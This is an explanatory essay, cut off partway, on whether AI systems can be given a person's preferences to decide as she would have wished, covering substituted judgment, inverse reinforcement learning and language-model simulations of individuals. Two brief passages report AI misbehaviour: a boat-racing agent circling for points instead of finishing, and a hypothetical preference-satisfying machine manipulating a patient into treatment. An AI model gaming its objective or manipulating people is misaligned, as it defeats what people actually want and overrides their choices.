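# Can an AI system be given a person's preferences so that it decides as that person would have wished?

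## What it means to decide as another person would have wished

People often have to decide for someone who cannot decide for herself. Relatives choose treatments for unconscious patients, and courts manage the property of people who can no longer manage it. Under a common standard in law and medical ethics, whoever decides should choose as the other person would have chosen. A developer can now give an AI system the same task by supplying it with one person's choices, messages and stated wishes and letting it act for her, sometimes in circumstances she never faced. Whether the system can decide as she would have wished depends partly on what "as she would have wished" means.

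Suppose a woman writes at 60 that she puts comfort before a longer life. At 75 she cannot speak for herself, and her doctors can offer a treatment that did not exist when she wrote the note. It would give her two more years, with some loss of memory. A person or a system has to accept or refuse it for her.

"As she would have wished" has three readings. It could mean what she would choose if she could answer now, what she would endorse after learning the facts and reflecting on them, or what her note from 15 years ago implies. Often all three give the same answer. But suppose she dreaded hospitals all her life and thought the dread foolish. If asked now, she would probably refuse. On reflection she might accept, because she cared about seeing her grandchildren grow up. Her note seems at first to favour refusal, but in it she was weighing comfort against time, whereas this treatment would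 damage her memory.

### Substituted judgment, the older form of the task

Substituted judgment is the standard that a surrogate, someone who decides for a person who cannot, should decide as that person would have if able. According to Phillips and Wendler's *Clarifying substituted judgement* (2014), English courts devised the standard in the 19th century for disputes about money, beginning with a case in 1815. At the time, the law let courts spend an incapacitated person's property only for that person's benefit, even when the owner would plainly have wanted to help a relative in need. Asking what the owner would have wanted let judges avoid this restriction. American courts extended the standard to medicine in the 1970s. Patients often need surrogates. Phillips and Wendler cite a study in which 47% of adults over 65 required a surrogate's decision within 48 hours of entering hospital.

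The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the orthodox order of standards for a surrogate. The surrogate first honours any advance directive, a document in which the patient said beforehand what should happen if she lost the capacity to decide. Without one, the surrogate uses substituted judgment. If too little is known about the patient for that, the surrogate follows her best interests, meaning what would be good for her. The American Medical Association advises physicians to help surrogates draw on the patient's recorded preferences, her views about how life should be lived, how she constructed her life story, and her attitudes to sickness and to particular procedures. The woman's note is a loose directive. It does not settle whether to accept the new treatment, so her surrogate has to reconstruct a decision she never made.

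Courts and commentators usually describe that reconstruction in the terms of the first reading, as doing what the patient would do. Phillips and Wendler think this is a good rule of thumb but a bad definition. They imagine an unconscious patient who needs intravenous antibiotics but always avoided needles, and would decline the treatment if she could. They argue that if she avoided needles out of a religious conviction that injections violate something sacred, the surrogate has a strong reason to decline as well. But if she avoided them out of a fear that she regretted and never managed to overcome, her past refusals give the surrogate no reason to withhold the antibiotics. On their account, the surrogate should be guided by the life the patient valued for herself. They say the same of a patient who habitually misjudged probabilities, because repeating his errors on his behalf would not respect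 him.

This can go wrong when the person can still speak for herself. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, considers someone who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows she ought to have it. A machine built to satisfy her preferences might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and then push or manipulate her into it. Wright argues from Kant that the machine should first respect her refusal and then help her with the fear. Phillips and Wendler also accept that a competent adult's choice deserves respect, even when it is unwise or at odds with her own values. Their argument is about what to do once she can no longer make one. It therefore applies to an AI system acting for the woman at 75, while a system acting for a healthy user mostly faces the situation Wright describes.

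Even the first reading has no single answer until someone fills in the details. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, points out that "what the patient would have decided if competent" leaves open how competent she is, what mood she is in, what she believes and who is influencing her. A surrogate might imagine her on the last day she could decide, at her most capable, or as she typically behaved, and each could lead to a different decision. Broström favours good conditions, in which the patient is well informed, unhurried and not unduly swayed by others. That choice is defensible, but it brings the first reading much closer to the second.

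### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not she has stated it or acted on it. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose the woman ranks two more years with some memory loss first, comfort care and an earlier death second, and a long stay on a ventilator third. The numbers 10, 6 and 0 represent this ranking, and so do 10, 8 and 0.

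Such numbers exist only if the ranking meets certain conditions, and Wright names two of them. Completeness means that she can rank any two outcomes or count them as equally good. Transitivity means that if she prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third. If she instead preferred the ventilator to the two years, her preferences would run in a circle, and no numbers could fit them because each outcome would need a higher number than itself.

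The two sets of numbers lead to the same choices when outcomes are certain, but can lead to different ones under risk. Suppose the treatment has a 0.7 probability of bringing the two good years and a 0.3 probability of leaving her on the ventilator. The usual rule multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results, which gives the treatment 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The treatment is therefore the better choice if comfort care is rated 6, but not if it is rated 8. A system that knew her ranking perfectly could still choose wrongly, because it would also need to know how much worse she thought one outcome was than another.

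A person's stated preference is what she says she wants, as in the note. Her revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, and her reflective preference is what she would want after informed reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes finer distinctions among the things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, and values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do.

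Gabriel finds problems with each. An agent that follows instructions to the letter can miss their purpose. In one boat-racing game, an agent trained to maximise its score circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. A system that read the woman's note literally might refuse her a flu injection because it hurts. Behaviour can also mislead, since people choose in ignorance or under addiction, and some ask for little because they have learned to expect little. Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning helps, but somebody has to decide what counts as a correction, and a fully informed person can still want something harmful. Acting on interests or values is a different task from deciding as the person would have wished. A system that served the woman's interests would accept the treatment if two more years were good for her, whatever she had wanted.

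### Four steps, each of which can fail

To decide as a person would have wished, a system (or a surrogate) has to obtain her preferences, represent them in a usable form, apply them to the new case, and have authority to act on them at the later date. The "instantiation problem", a descriptive label rather than an established term, is the difficulty of doing all four so that her preferences determine what the system does in a particular case.

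Obtaining the preferences is hard because, as Gabriel notes, behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people actually face, so it provides little evidence of what they would want in emergencies and other rare events. The woman, for example, has bought thousands of meals but may never have had to decide whether to give up memory for more time.

Representing a person's preferences in a system can lose information that the evidence contained. By "comfort before a longer life", she might have meant a strict priority, so that no number of extra years could outweigh any pain. More likely she meant that comfort should count heavily, but that she would accept a sore arm for another decade of life. Her words fit both readings, and if a programmer picks the wrong one, more computing power will not correct the error.

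Directives cannot realistically cover every combination of illness and treatment, as Broström says. In the new case, the treatment did not exist when she stated her preferences, and she never mentioned memory. Her values may also leave several options open. Phillips and Wendler observe that the life a person wants to lead seldom determines which restaurant they go to, and that there may be no single correct choice for an incapacitated patient's surrogate to find.

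Even a perfect forecast of a patient's choice would not by itself show that anyone should act on it. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses the philosopher Daniel Brudney's comparison of two patients who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One is a devout Jehovah's Witness of long standing. The other converted recently, is not very devout and has belonged to several faiths. Brudney holds that the prediction nearly settles the matter for the first patient but may carry much less weight for the second, whose refusal is less firmly rooted in his life. Even a clear instruction may no longer be binding after a patient's circumstances change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who once thought life with dementia degrading and asked that nobody prolong it, but who now has dementia and enjoys gardening and music.

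### What to compare a prediction with

Suppose a relative or a program predicts the woman's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about treatment and gets 70 right. Tossing a coin would get about 50. If people her age refuse most of the treatments on the list, answering "no" every time might get 65, so a score of 70 would reflect very little about her in particular. Comparing the score with chance, and with what anyone could guess about people like her, guards against mistaking it for insight into her. Phillips and Wendler report that surrogates predict patients' choices only slightly better than chance when a scenario involves a large change in health.

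The other comparison is with the woman herself. If she answers the same 100 questions a month later, the share of answers she repeats is her test-retest agreement. A predictor that gets 70 right does nearly as well as she does if she repeats 75 answers, but poorly if she repeats 98. A predictor can also exceed her test-retest agreement. If she would answer "yes" to a question nine times in ten, varying at random, two of her own answers would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a predictor that always said "yes" would be right 90% of the time. Low agreement may mean that she was inattentive, changed her mind, or never had a settled preference.

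Studies of surrogates ask people what they would want in an imagined condition and score the surrogate against their answers. Broström doubts this whole method, because a preference about a hypothetical situation is not the same as the decision the person would make in it, which nobody can observe. He concludes that studies of this design could never show that surrogates are bad at substituted judgment. He is right, but these studies also could not show that surrogates, or systems that predict preferences, are good at it.

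### From surrogates to machines

In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people actually want, a common starting point is a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who objects to what he calls the standard model, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. The usual warning is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. "If we cannot transfer those objectives perfectly to the machine", Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook (quoted by Wright), we need a machine that pursues our objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, welcome this proposal but object that people sometimes want things that are not worth having. Their objection is about what a machine ought to do, all things considered. Whether a machine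 can do what one particular person would have wished is a narrower question, on which there are five main views.

One view is that a machine can infer a person's preferences from her past choices. This is the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to the goals that would explain it. Another is that a language model can be given data about her and told to choose as she would. A third is that the machine should work out what she would want after informed reflection, and follow that even where she would have chosen differently. Others deny that there is always a preference to find. In a hard choice, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good either, she may have no preference until she decides. The last view, which includes Russell's uncertain machine, keeps the person deciding. The system asks her, defers to her and stays within limits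 she has agreed to, but by 75 the woman can no longer answer, so it has only those limits to follow.

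## The view that preferences can be inferred from past choices

This view starts from the large amount of evidence a person's choices leave behind. By 75, the woman who wrote the note has chosen tens of thousands of meals, journeys, purchases and ways to spend an evening. She also gave things up to make those choices. Anyone can say that family matters, but she paid for the train to see her grandchildren and gave up her Saturdays to do it. A few goals can also explain many choices. A friend who has noticed that she will pay for quiet and hates to be hurried can guess which hotel she would book in a city she has never visited.

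Researchers try to recover goals instead of only copying behaviour because goals apply to new cases. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled two of the robot's legs, a program that had learned to imitate the demonstrated movements failed completely, while one that had inferred the goal behind them learned to crawl.

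Economists use the same idea to forecast responses to policies that have no precedent. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has changed so little that past data give little indication of how Danes would respond to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), whose study Rawat and Rust report, estimated people's preferences about cars from their choices under the high tax, then used the estimates to predict their choices under other taxes. The estimates implied that cutting the car tax and raising the fuel tax would leave most Danes better off, increase total revenue from cars and reduce carbon emissions. This forecast does not test the method, but a method that only summarised past behaviour could not have produced it.

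Google has tested the approach on 110 million trips, according to Rawat and Rust. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how a team used the trips travellers took to infer their preferences among routes, which trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Worldwide, the route that scored best on the inferred preferences matched the driver's whole route 49.6% of the time, against 42.8% for a hand-designed rule that used travel time and a set of penalties. The team did not need to learn a separate habit for every destination, because once each stretch of road had a score, a standard search could find the best route between any two points, even if no driver in the data had travelled between them.

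These preferences describe a region's travellers as a group, though, because the team pooled trips after removing the users' identities. The result shows that a compact set of goals can predict choices between new pairs of places, but not how well anyone could recover the goals of a single person, who supplies far fewer trips and may have unusual tastes.

### From choices to goals, step by step

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, a rule that gives points for what happens at each step, and learns which actions collect the most points over time. In the inverse problem, the program receives the actions and has to find the reward function. The utility of a course of action is the sum of its points, usually with later points counting for less.

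A programmer first describes the person's situation: which options she has at each moment, where each is likely to lead, and how much less a later benefit counts than an immediate one. The programmer also lists features of outcomes that might matter to her, such as time, cost or steep hills, and gives each a starting weight. The program then works out how someone with those weights would behave and compares the result with what she did. If this imagined person climbs twice as many hills as she did, the program makes hills count more heavily against a route. It keeps adjusting the weights until the imagined behaviour matches hers, on average, in every feature.

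The comparison depends on a behavioural model, an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. In the simplest model, she always takes the best option, so a single inconsistent lunch would contradict it. Most work therefore uses a noisy-choice model, or Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). The number β measures how consistently she acts on her preferences. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option.

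Suppose she chooses salad over cake at 8 lunches out of 10. The model gives the odds of salad against cake as exp(β × gap), where the gap is the utility of salad minus the utility of cake. The observed odds are 8 to 2, or 4, so β × gap = ln 4, which is about 1.39. If β is 1, the gap is 1.39. If β is 0.1, the gap is 13.9. In the first case she has a mild preference and follows it fairly steadily, and in the second she cares ten times as much about salad but is far more erratic. No number of further lunches would tell the two apart, because the data fix only the product. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, gives the general rule: rescaling all the rewards and adjusting the noise to match leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. (Ten lunches is also a thin record. A person with no preference at all would choose salad eight or more times in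 ten about 5% of the time.)

This ambiguity is often harmless. If β is the same for all her choices, a wrong value multiplies every utility by the same factor, which changes neither her ranking of options nor her attitude to gambles. But people take more care over some choices than others. She may pick lunch in a hurry and think about an operation for weeks. A figure of 1.39 would then represent one strength of preference in her lunches and another in her medical decisions, and a system that treated the two as equal would misjudge how she would trade one against the other.

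Rawat and Rust show that economists and computer scientists reached nearly the same formula but explain the noise differently. In the economists' version, she makes the best choice every time, and her behaviour looks random only because she knows things that the observer does not. In some versions from machine learning, she makes mistakes. Both explanations can fit the ten lunches equally well, but they imply different actions for a machine. If she ate cake twice by mistake, the machine should order salad every day, but if she ate it on two colleagues' birthdays, a machine that always ordered salad would get those two days wrong.

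### Mistakes that all point the same way

Many human errors are systematic rather than random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A noisy-choice model, which treats errors as random, could predict her next cigarette very well, but it would infer that she values smoking because she makes the same error every day.

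Their own model allows for two systematic departures from good planning, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They model the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting. In a simple form, an outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 counts for only $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, she prefers the $110, which now counts for $3.44, against $3.23 for the $100. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

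The researchers put such people on a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes a donut store and she eats there instead. If she had simply wanted donuts, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. Her path makes sense if she preferred the café when she set out and did not foresee that the donuts would tempt her once they were close. Beth has similar preferences but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. A program that uses only the noisy-choice model can only treat both walks as random error. Evans and colleagues' program calculates how probable every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise is, given the path.

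False beliefs can also explain a choice. If the map also has a noodle shop that is closed, Beth might have made her detour because she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, then settled for the café when she found the door locked. The path alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the program keeps both possibilities open.

In one case, a person eats at the donut store twice and at the café once, after taking the longer route. The program, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A version that doesn't allow for it infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% judged that she preferred the café.

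That agreement is weak evidence, because 54 per cent of 50 people is 27, and tossing coins would often produce as many. Other parts of the study are more persuasive. When 120 people rated explanations of the two walks, they rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. But the walkers were invented, so nobody could check what they really preferred. The study shows that the program's inferences about a simple case are much like people's. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

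### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which errors a person could make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without such a choice, an observer cannot learn a person's errors and preferences together from her behaviour. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns her preferences into actions, including her reasoning, biases and blunders. An observer sees only her actions, which many different pairs of planner and reward function could produce.

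Two of the woman's daily choices are enough to show the problem. She eats salad although she could have cake, and she walks home although she could take the bus. The table gives four explanations of these choices and, for each explanation, the value of each option to her.

| How she chooses | Salad / cake | Walk / bus | What a machine serving these values would pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever she values more | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Salad, walk |
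| Takes whatever she values less | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Cake, bus |
| Has salad and walks, whatever she values | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything |
| Chooses food well and transport badly | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Salad, bus |

All four explanations fit every day of her life. The first three pair a rational planner with some reward function R, an anti-rational planner with −R, and an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, and such pairs can be constructed for any behaviour. The fourth is less absurd than the second or third, since many people would rather take the bus but walk out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), they add that a machine with no other information has no safe policy, because whatever policy it follows, some possible reward function would make the result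 at least half as bad as the worst that could have happened.

Preferring the simplest explanation, which helps scientists reject many absurd theories that fit the data, does little to rule out absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The absurd explanations come very close to that limit. A programmer can write one by taking the program for the woman's behaviour and adding a line that awards one point for whatever she does. Changing it to the anti-rational version takes little more than two minus signs.

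The explanation that people would recognise as correct is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2004) in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of her would have to give the size of this effect on her choices and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear the arguments, so the correct account contains judgements that are not in the record of behaviour.

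The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation within a given environment, so the difficulty cannot come from a shortage of data. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short, because in a language designed for the purpose the correct explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be, and that reversing both planner and reward changes an explanation's length very little. They only conjecture that the correct explanation is longer, and their support for this is mostly qualitative.

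The first assumption also limits what the result means for a machine that acts for someone. If the machine could already predict what she would do in every situation, it could decide as she would have chosen without separating her preferences from her errors. The result matters when the machine should depart from her choices because they were mistakes, as with the patient in Phillips and Wendler's example who avoided needles out of a fear she regretted. It also matters when she faces options outside the environment in which anyone observed her.

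### The best café or the nearest one

A second kind of ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how the woman makes mistakes. Every working day for three years, she has lunch at the café beside her office. She may like the food, or the café may just be the nearest. Either explanation would correctly predict all of her roughly 700 lunches, so those lunches can't show which is right. Then her employer moves across the city. A system ordering her lunch should still use the old café if she went there for the food, but should find one beside the new office if she went there because it was close.

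Chance makes this harder to notice. Suppose she takes a bus that arrives on time on 90% of days instead of a taxi that would be worth 7 points to her. Perhaps arriving on time is worth 10 points and arriving late is worth nothing, so the bus is worth 9 on average. Or perhaps she enjoys the bus ride, which is worth 9 points to her even when the bus is late. Both explanations fit her choice. If roadworks then make the bus late on half of all days, its average value falls to 5 under the first explanation, and she should take the taxi. Under the second, the bus is still worth 9, and she should keep taking it.

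There is a similar ambiguity in attitudes to the future. Suppose a reward function adds 900 points when she sits down in the café and takes away 1,000 when she gets up one step later. If each step of delay multiplies value by 0.9, the later loss counts for exactly 900 when she sits down, so the two cancel and don't affect her choices. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone determines a reward function only up to adjustments of this kind, even with unlimited data and a correct noisy-choice model. These adjustments have no effect until something else changes. For example, if a machine uses 0.91 in place of 0.9, the adjustment takes 10 points off every visit to the café, which might be enough for the machine to keep her away from a place she likes.

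Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains under each of the standard behavioural models. Partial identifiability means that the data narrow the reward function down to a set but not to a single member. If the machine acts in the environment where it learned, the ambiguity is harmless, because the best course of action under any reward function in the set is also best under the true one. They prove that no such guarantee is possible if the environment changes. After even a slight change in where actions lead, or in how steeply the machine discounts the future, two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as the paper's measure allows.

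This is less serious for most purposes than it sounds, because it describes the worst case over all mathematically possible preferences. A change of one percentage point in the bus's punctuality would matter a great deal to her only if she cared enormously about arriving on time or, stranger still, about arriving late. For instance, 109 points for arriving on time and −891 for arriving late also average 9 if the bus is on time on 90% of days, but the average falls to −1 if it is on time on 89%. A sensible system would treat such tastes as very unlikely, but that assumption about her would not come from the lunches and bus rides. The café example does not depend on her having strange tastes.

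### When the model of the person is wrong

Every behavioural model is wrong to some degree, and Skalse and Abate find that the effect of a small error depends on the kind of error. If the noisy-choice model uses the wrong value of β, the rewards it infers still rank courses of action correctly. If the machine only has to identify the best action, it is enough that the person chooses that action more often than any other. But even slight errors in the discount rate, or in beliefs about where actions lead, can badly distort the result. This is a problem because most methods assume that people discount at a constant rate, whereas a large body of research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, as Alice and Beth do.

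*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It also shows that arbitrarily small errors in the model of a person can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but it identifies conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model. In its experiments, better models of people consistently gave better estimates of their rewards. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems rarely have, and that two very different reward functions can count as close by its measure. The two works are still compatible, because Skalse and Abate describe what can go wrong, while the 2022 experiments show what happened in the cases tested.

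Simulations suggest that wrong assumptions about how a person chooses make preferences harder to infer than irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of an irrational agent with inference that always assumed noisy choice. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than any difference between types of irrationality, and some types even made preferences easier to infer. One agent could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of another further off. A program that assumed the agent could see everything inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one, or better.

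An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose the woman orders liver because the kitchen has run out of everything else. A system that assumes the whole menu was available will infer that she loves liver, and may keep ordering it for her. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the most extreme case the inference moves towards the opposite of the true preferences. Some mistakes about the options do much less harm than others, so a designer unsure of what was available could favour assumptions that would do less harm if wrong. Purchase records are especially prone to this problem because they list what a customer bought but seldom what had sold out.

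### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes every day, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as roughly rational and which preferences are likely "normative assumptions". Armstrong later proposed a way to use them to assemble a person's utility function. It is reasonable to rule out the anti-rational woman, and every working system does so before it sees any data, but the proof establishes that somebody has to make that decision. This matters little in obvious cases, but for the smoker, or for someone who works through every weekend and says she enjoys it, the designer's idea of a mistake may determine which preferences the system infers.

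Researchers keep improving these assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning how to get what she wants. Earlier methods treated her way of choosing as fixed. In a new city, her first ten restaurant visits are weaker evidence of her tastes than her next ten, and a method that weights them equally will treat choices she made out of ignorance as preferences.

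Observing a person in varied conditions can help explain her choices. If the woman still walks twenty minutes to her old café after her office moves, she probably went there for the food. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that observing choices in two environments can determine the rewards up to a constant, if the environments differ enough in where actions lead. The proof relies on a correct model of how the person chooses, so varied conditions do not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Someone who always chooses against her own preferences could do so in every environment. Researchers can also rearrange a robot's surroundings at will, but they must wait for a person's circumstances to change. Even when a change such as the office move helps show whether the woman values the food or the short walk, it gives no evidence of how she weighs memory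 against extra years of life.

Economists can often infer more from past choices by fixing the value of one option in advance. In a study of serial fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026), which Rawat and Rust also report, readers could pay for the next episode or stop. The researchers set the value of stopping at zero, used that to work out the value of reading on, and then predicted how readers would respond if different episodes were free. Zero is a reasonable value for closing an app, but Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are not harmless. A model with the wrong fixed value can still fit past behaviour perfectly, and the mistake shows only in its predictions about new conditions. For many decisions in a person's life, it is hard to name an option whose value is obviously zero.

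Some ambiguity will remain after all this, but a machine can take it into account when planning. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing whatever does best under the least favourable of them. After the office moves, such a system might pick a café with decent food five minutes away, which would be tolerable on either explanation. The method works when some option is acceptable under all the remaining explanations. If the set contains both a reward function and its exact opposite, anything good by one is bad by the other, and the safest choice is something she would not care about either way. So this kind of caution cannot replace the normative assumptions.

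The most obvious extra evidence is what the smoker says. Her smoking shows what she chooses, and her complaint that she wishes she could stop shows that she regards the choice as a failure. The proof still applies to speech, because speaking is behaviour too. A woman who always chose what she disliked, and always said the opposite of what she thought, would say exactly the same things. Ruling her out requires only the assumption that people usually try to say what they mean, which few would dispute. In cooperative versions of inverse reinforcement learning, the person also knows that the machine is learning from her and can help it. But her account of herself is imperfect evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann point to research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and to other work on how poorly people see their own biases. If the smoker says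 on Monday that she wants to quit and on Friday that smoking is one of her few pleasures, the system still needs a way to decide which statement to rely on.

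## The view that a simulation of the person can decide for them

A developer could simulate the smoker without first settling which of her two statements expressed her real preference, or how many points a cigarette was worth to her. The developer could give a language model both statements, her messages and her account of the last time she tried to stop, and ask what she would do if her doctor offered her a place on a course next week. The model might predict that she would sign up and drop out after the third session.

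A simulation of a person, often called a digital twin, is a language model given data about one individual and told to answer or choose as that person would. The argument for letting a simulation decide is that it only needs to predict the person's choices. If it could do so reliably in each new situation, it would not need a separate list of her preferences, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would not be an obstacle.

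A simulation can also use material that a utility function leaves out. Suppose the woman who wrote the note had nursed her mother through dementia, and once told a friend that the worst day was when her mother stopped recognising her. Her lunches and bus rides contain no trace of this, and a programmer listing the features of outcomes that might matter to her would have to think of it in advance. A language model can connect the story as she told it to a treatment that causes some memory loss, even if the treatment is new. A good surrogate does much the same. The American Medical Association's advice to consider how a patient constructed her life story would serve quite well as a list of what to give the model.

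At best, a simulation gives the first of the three readings, what the patient would choose if she could answer now. A perfect simulation of the patient who feared needles would refuse the antibiotics, however much she regretted the fear. Asking a simulation to reflect before it answers belongs with the next view. Even on the first reading, a simulation is only as good as its predictions, and two large American studies have measured their accuracy.

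### How researchers build a simulation and question it

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised late 2026) compared 1,052 US adults with simulations of them. Each participant first spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer. It followed a script of 99 questions from the American Voices Project, which interviews Americans about their lives. The questions began with the participant's life story, moved on to family, health, money and politics, and ended with what they hoped for and valued most. After each reply, a language model either moved on or asked a follow-up question. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask which trails they remembered. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

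They then answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and opinions, and completed a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The simulation is a prompt. A program sends Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, a file containing the person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, with an instruction to answer "exactly as this person would". Each prompt also includes up to four questions with their permitted answers, and the model returns one answer to each question. The program sends the whole file again with each new set of questions, and to simulate someone else it sends that person's file instead.

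Fine-tuning, an optional extra step, also changes the model. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, on other participants' files and their answers to the test questions. They then tested it on people whose answers it had not been trained on.

The test means little if the simulation has already been given the answer. When the researchers gave it survey answers, they left out the answers to the questions they were about to ask, and for personality questions they left out every item about the same trait. They also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. Keeping those questions would have raised the interview simulations' score by three percentage points.

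### What the interview adds

The table gives the main results. The errors in the games are on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in paid games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Same prediction for everyone (commonest answer, average choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
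| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

A simulation that had only the person's age, sex, race and politics predicted their survey answers hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and the other survey answers raised accuracy to 72.8%, about two-thirds of the way from the accuracy of the most common answer to the rate at which people repeated their own answers. For personality scores on a five-point scale, the average error fell from 0.65 with demographics alone, the same as guessing the average for everyone, to 0.47 with the most information. People differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30.

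This is good evidence for the view, partly because the prompted model had never seen anyone in the study answer the questions it was predicting. A conventional statistical model that learned from other participants' answers to those questions reached 72.6%, almost exactly the same. Somebody facing a new kind of treatment has no large group of people whose choices a statistical model could learn from, so the ability to do without them matters. (Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after they had collected the data but before they made the latest revisions.)

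Park and colleagues also examined why the interviews made simulations more accurate. In a subset of 200 participants, the transcript contained the answer to about 10% of the survey questions and contained or implied it for 41%. For example, someone who has been "on disability for about 17 years" presumably has no supervisor at work, and someone who distrusts banks and prefers credit unions probably has little confidence in the banking system. Other inferences were looser, such as inferring a view on the death penalty from a remark about being very liberal. Transcripts gave a basis for only 24% of answers about social and moral attitudes, which are closer to what a surrogate needs. Even where the transcript offered no clear basis, interview simulations were about five points more accurate than demographic ones, and the researchers do not fully understand why.

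Most of the benefit remained when the researchers shortened or summarized the transcripts. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when they randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, and to 68.7% when they replaced it with a bullet-point summary, which kept the facts but lost the person's way of speaking. This counts against the argument from life history, since it suggests that the model mainly uses plain facts and positions. But the General Social Survey asks mostly blunt questions, so these figures don't show whether the story of the mother's dementia would count for more in a decision about memory.

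### Choices with money at stake

In one of the five games, the participant received $5 and decided how much to give to another participant, who had no say. In another, four people received $4 each and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Participants knew that one of the games would determine a bonus of up to $10.

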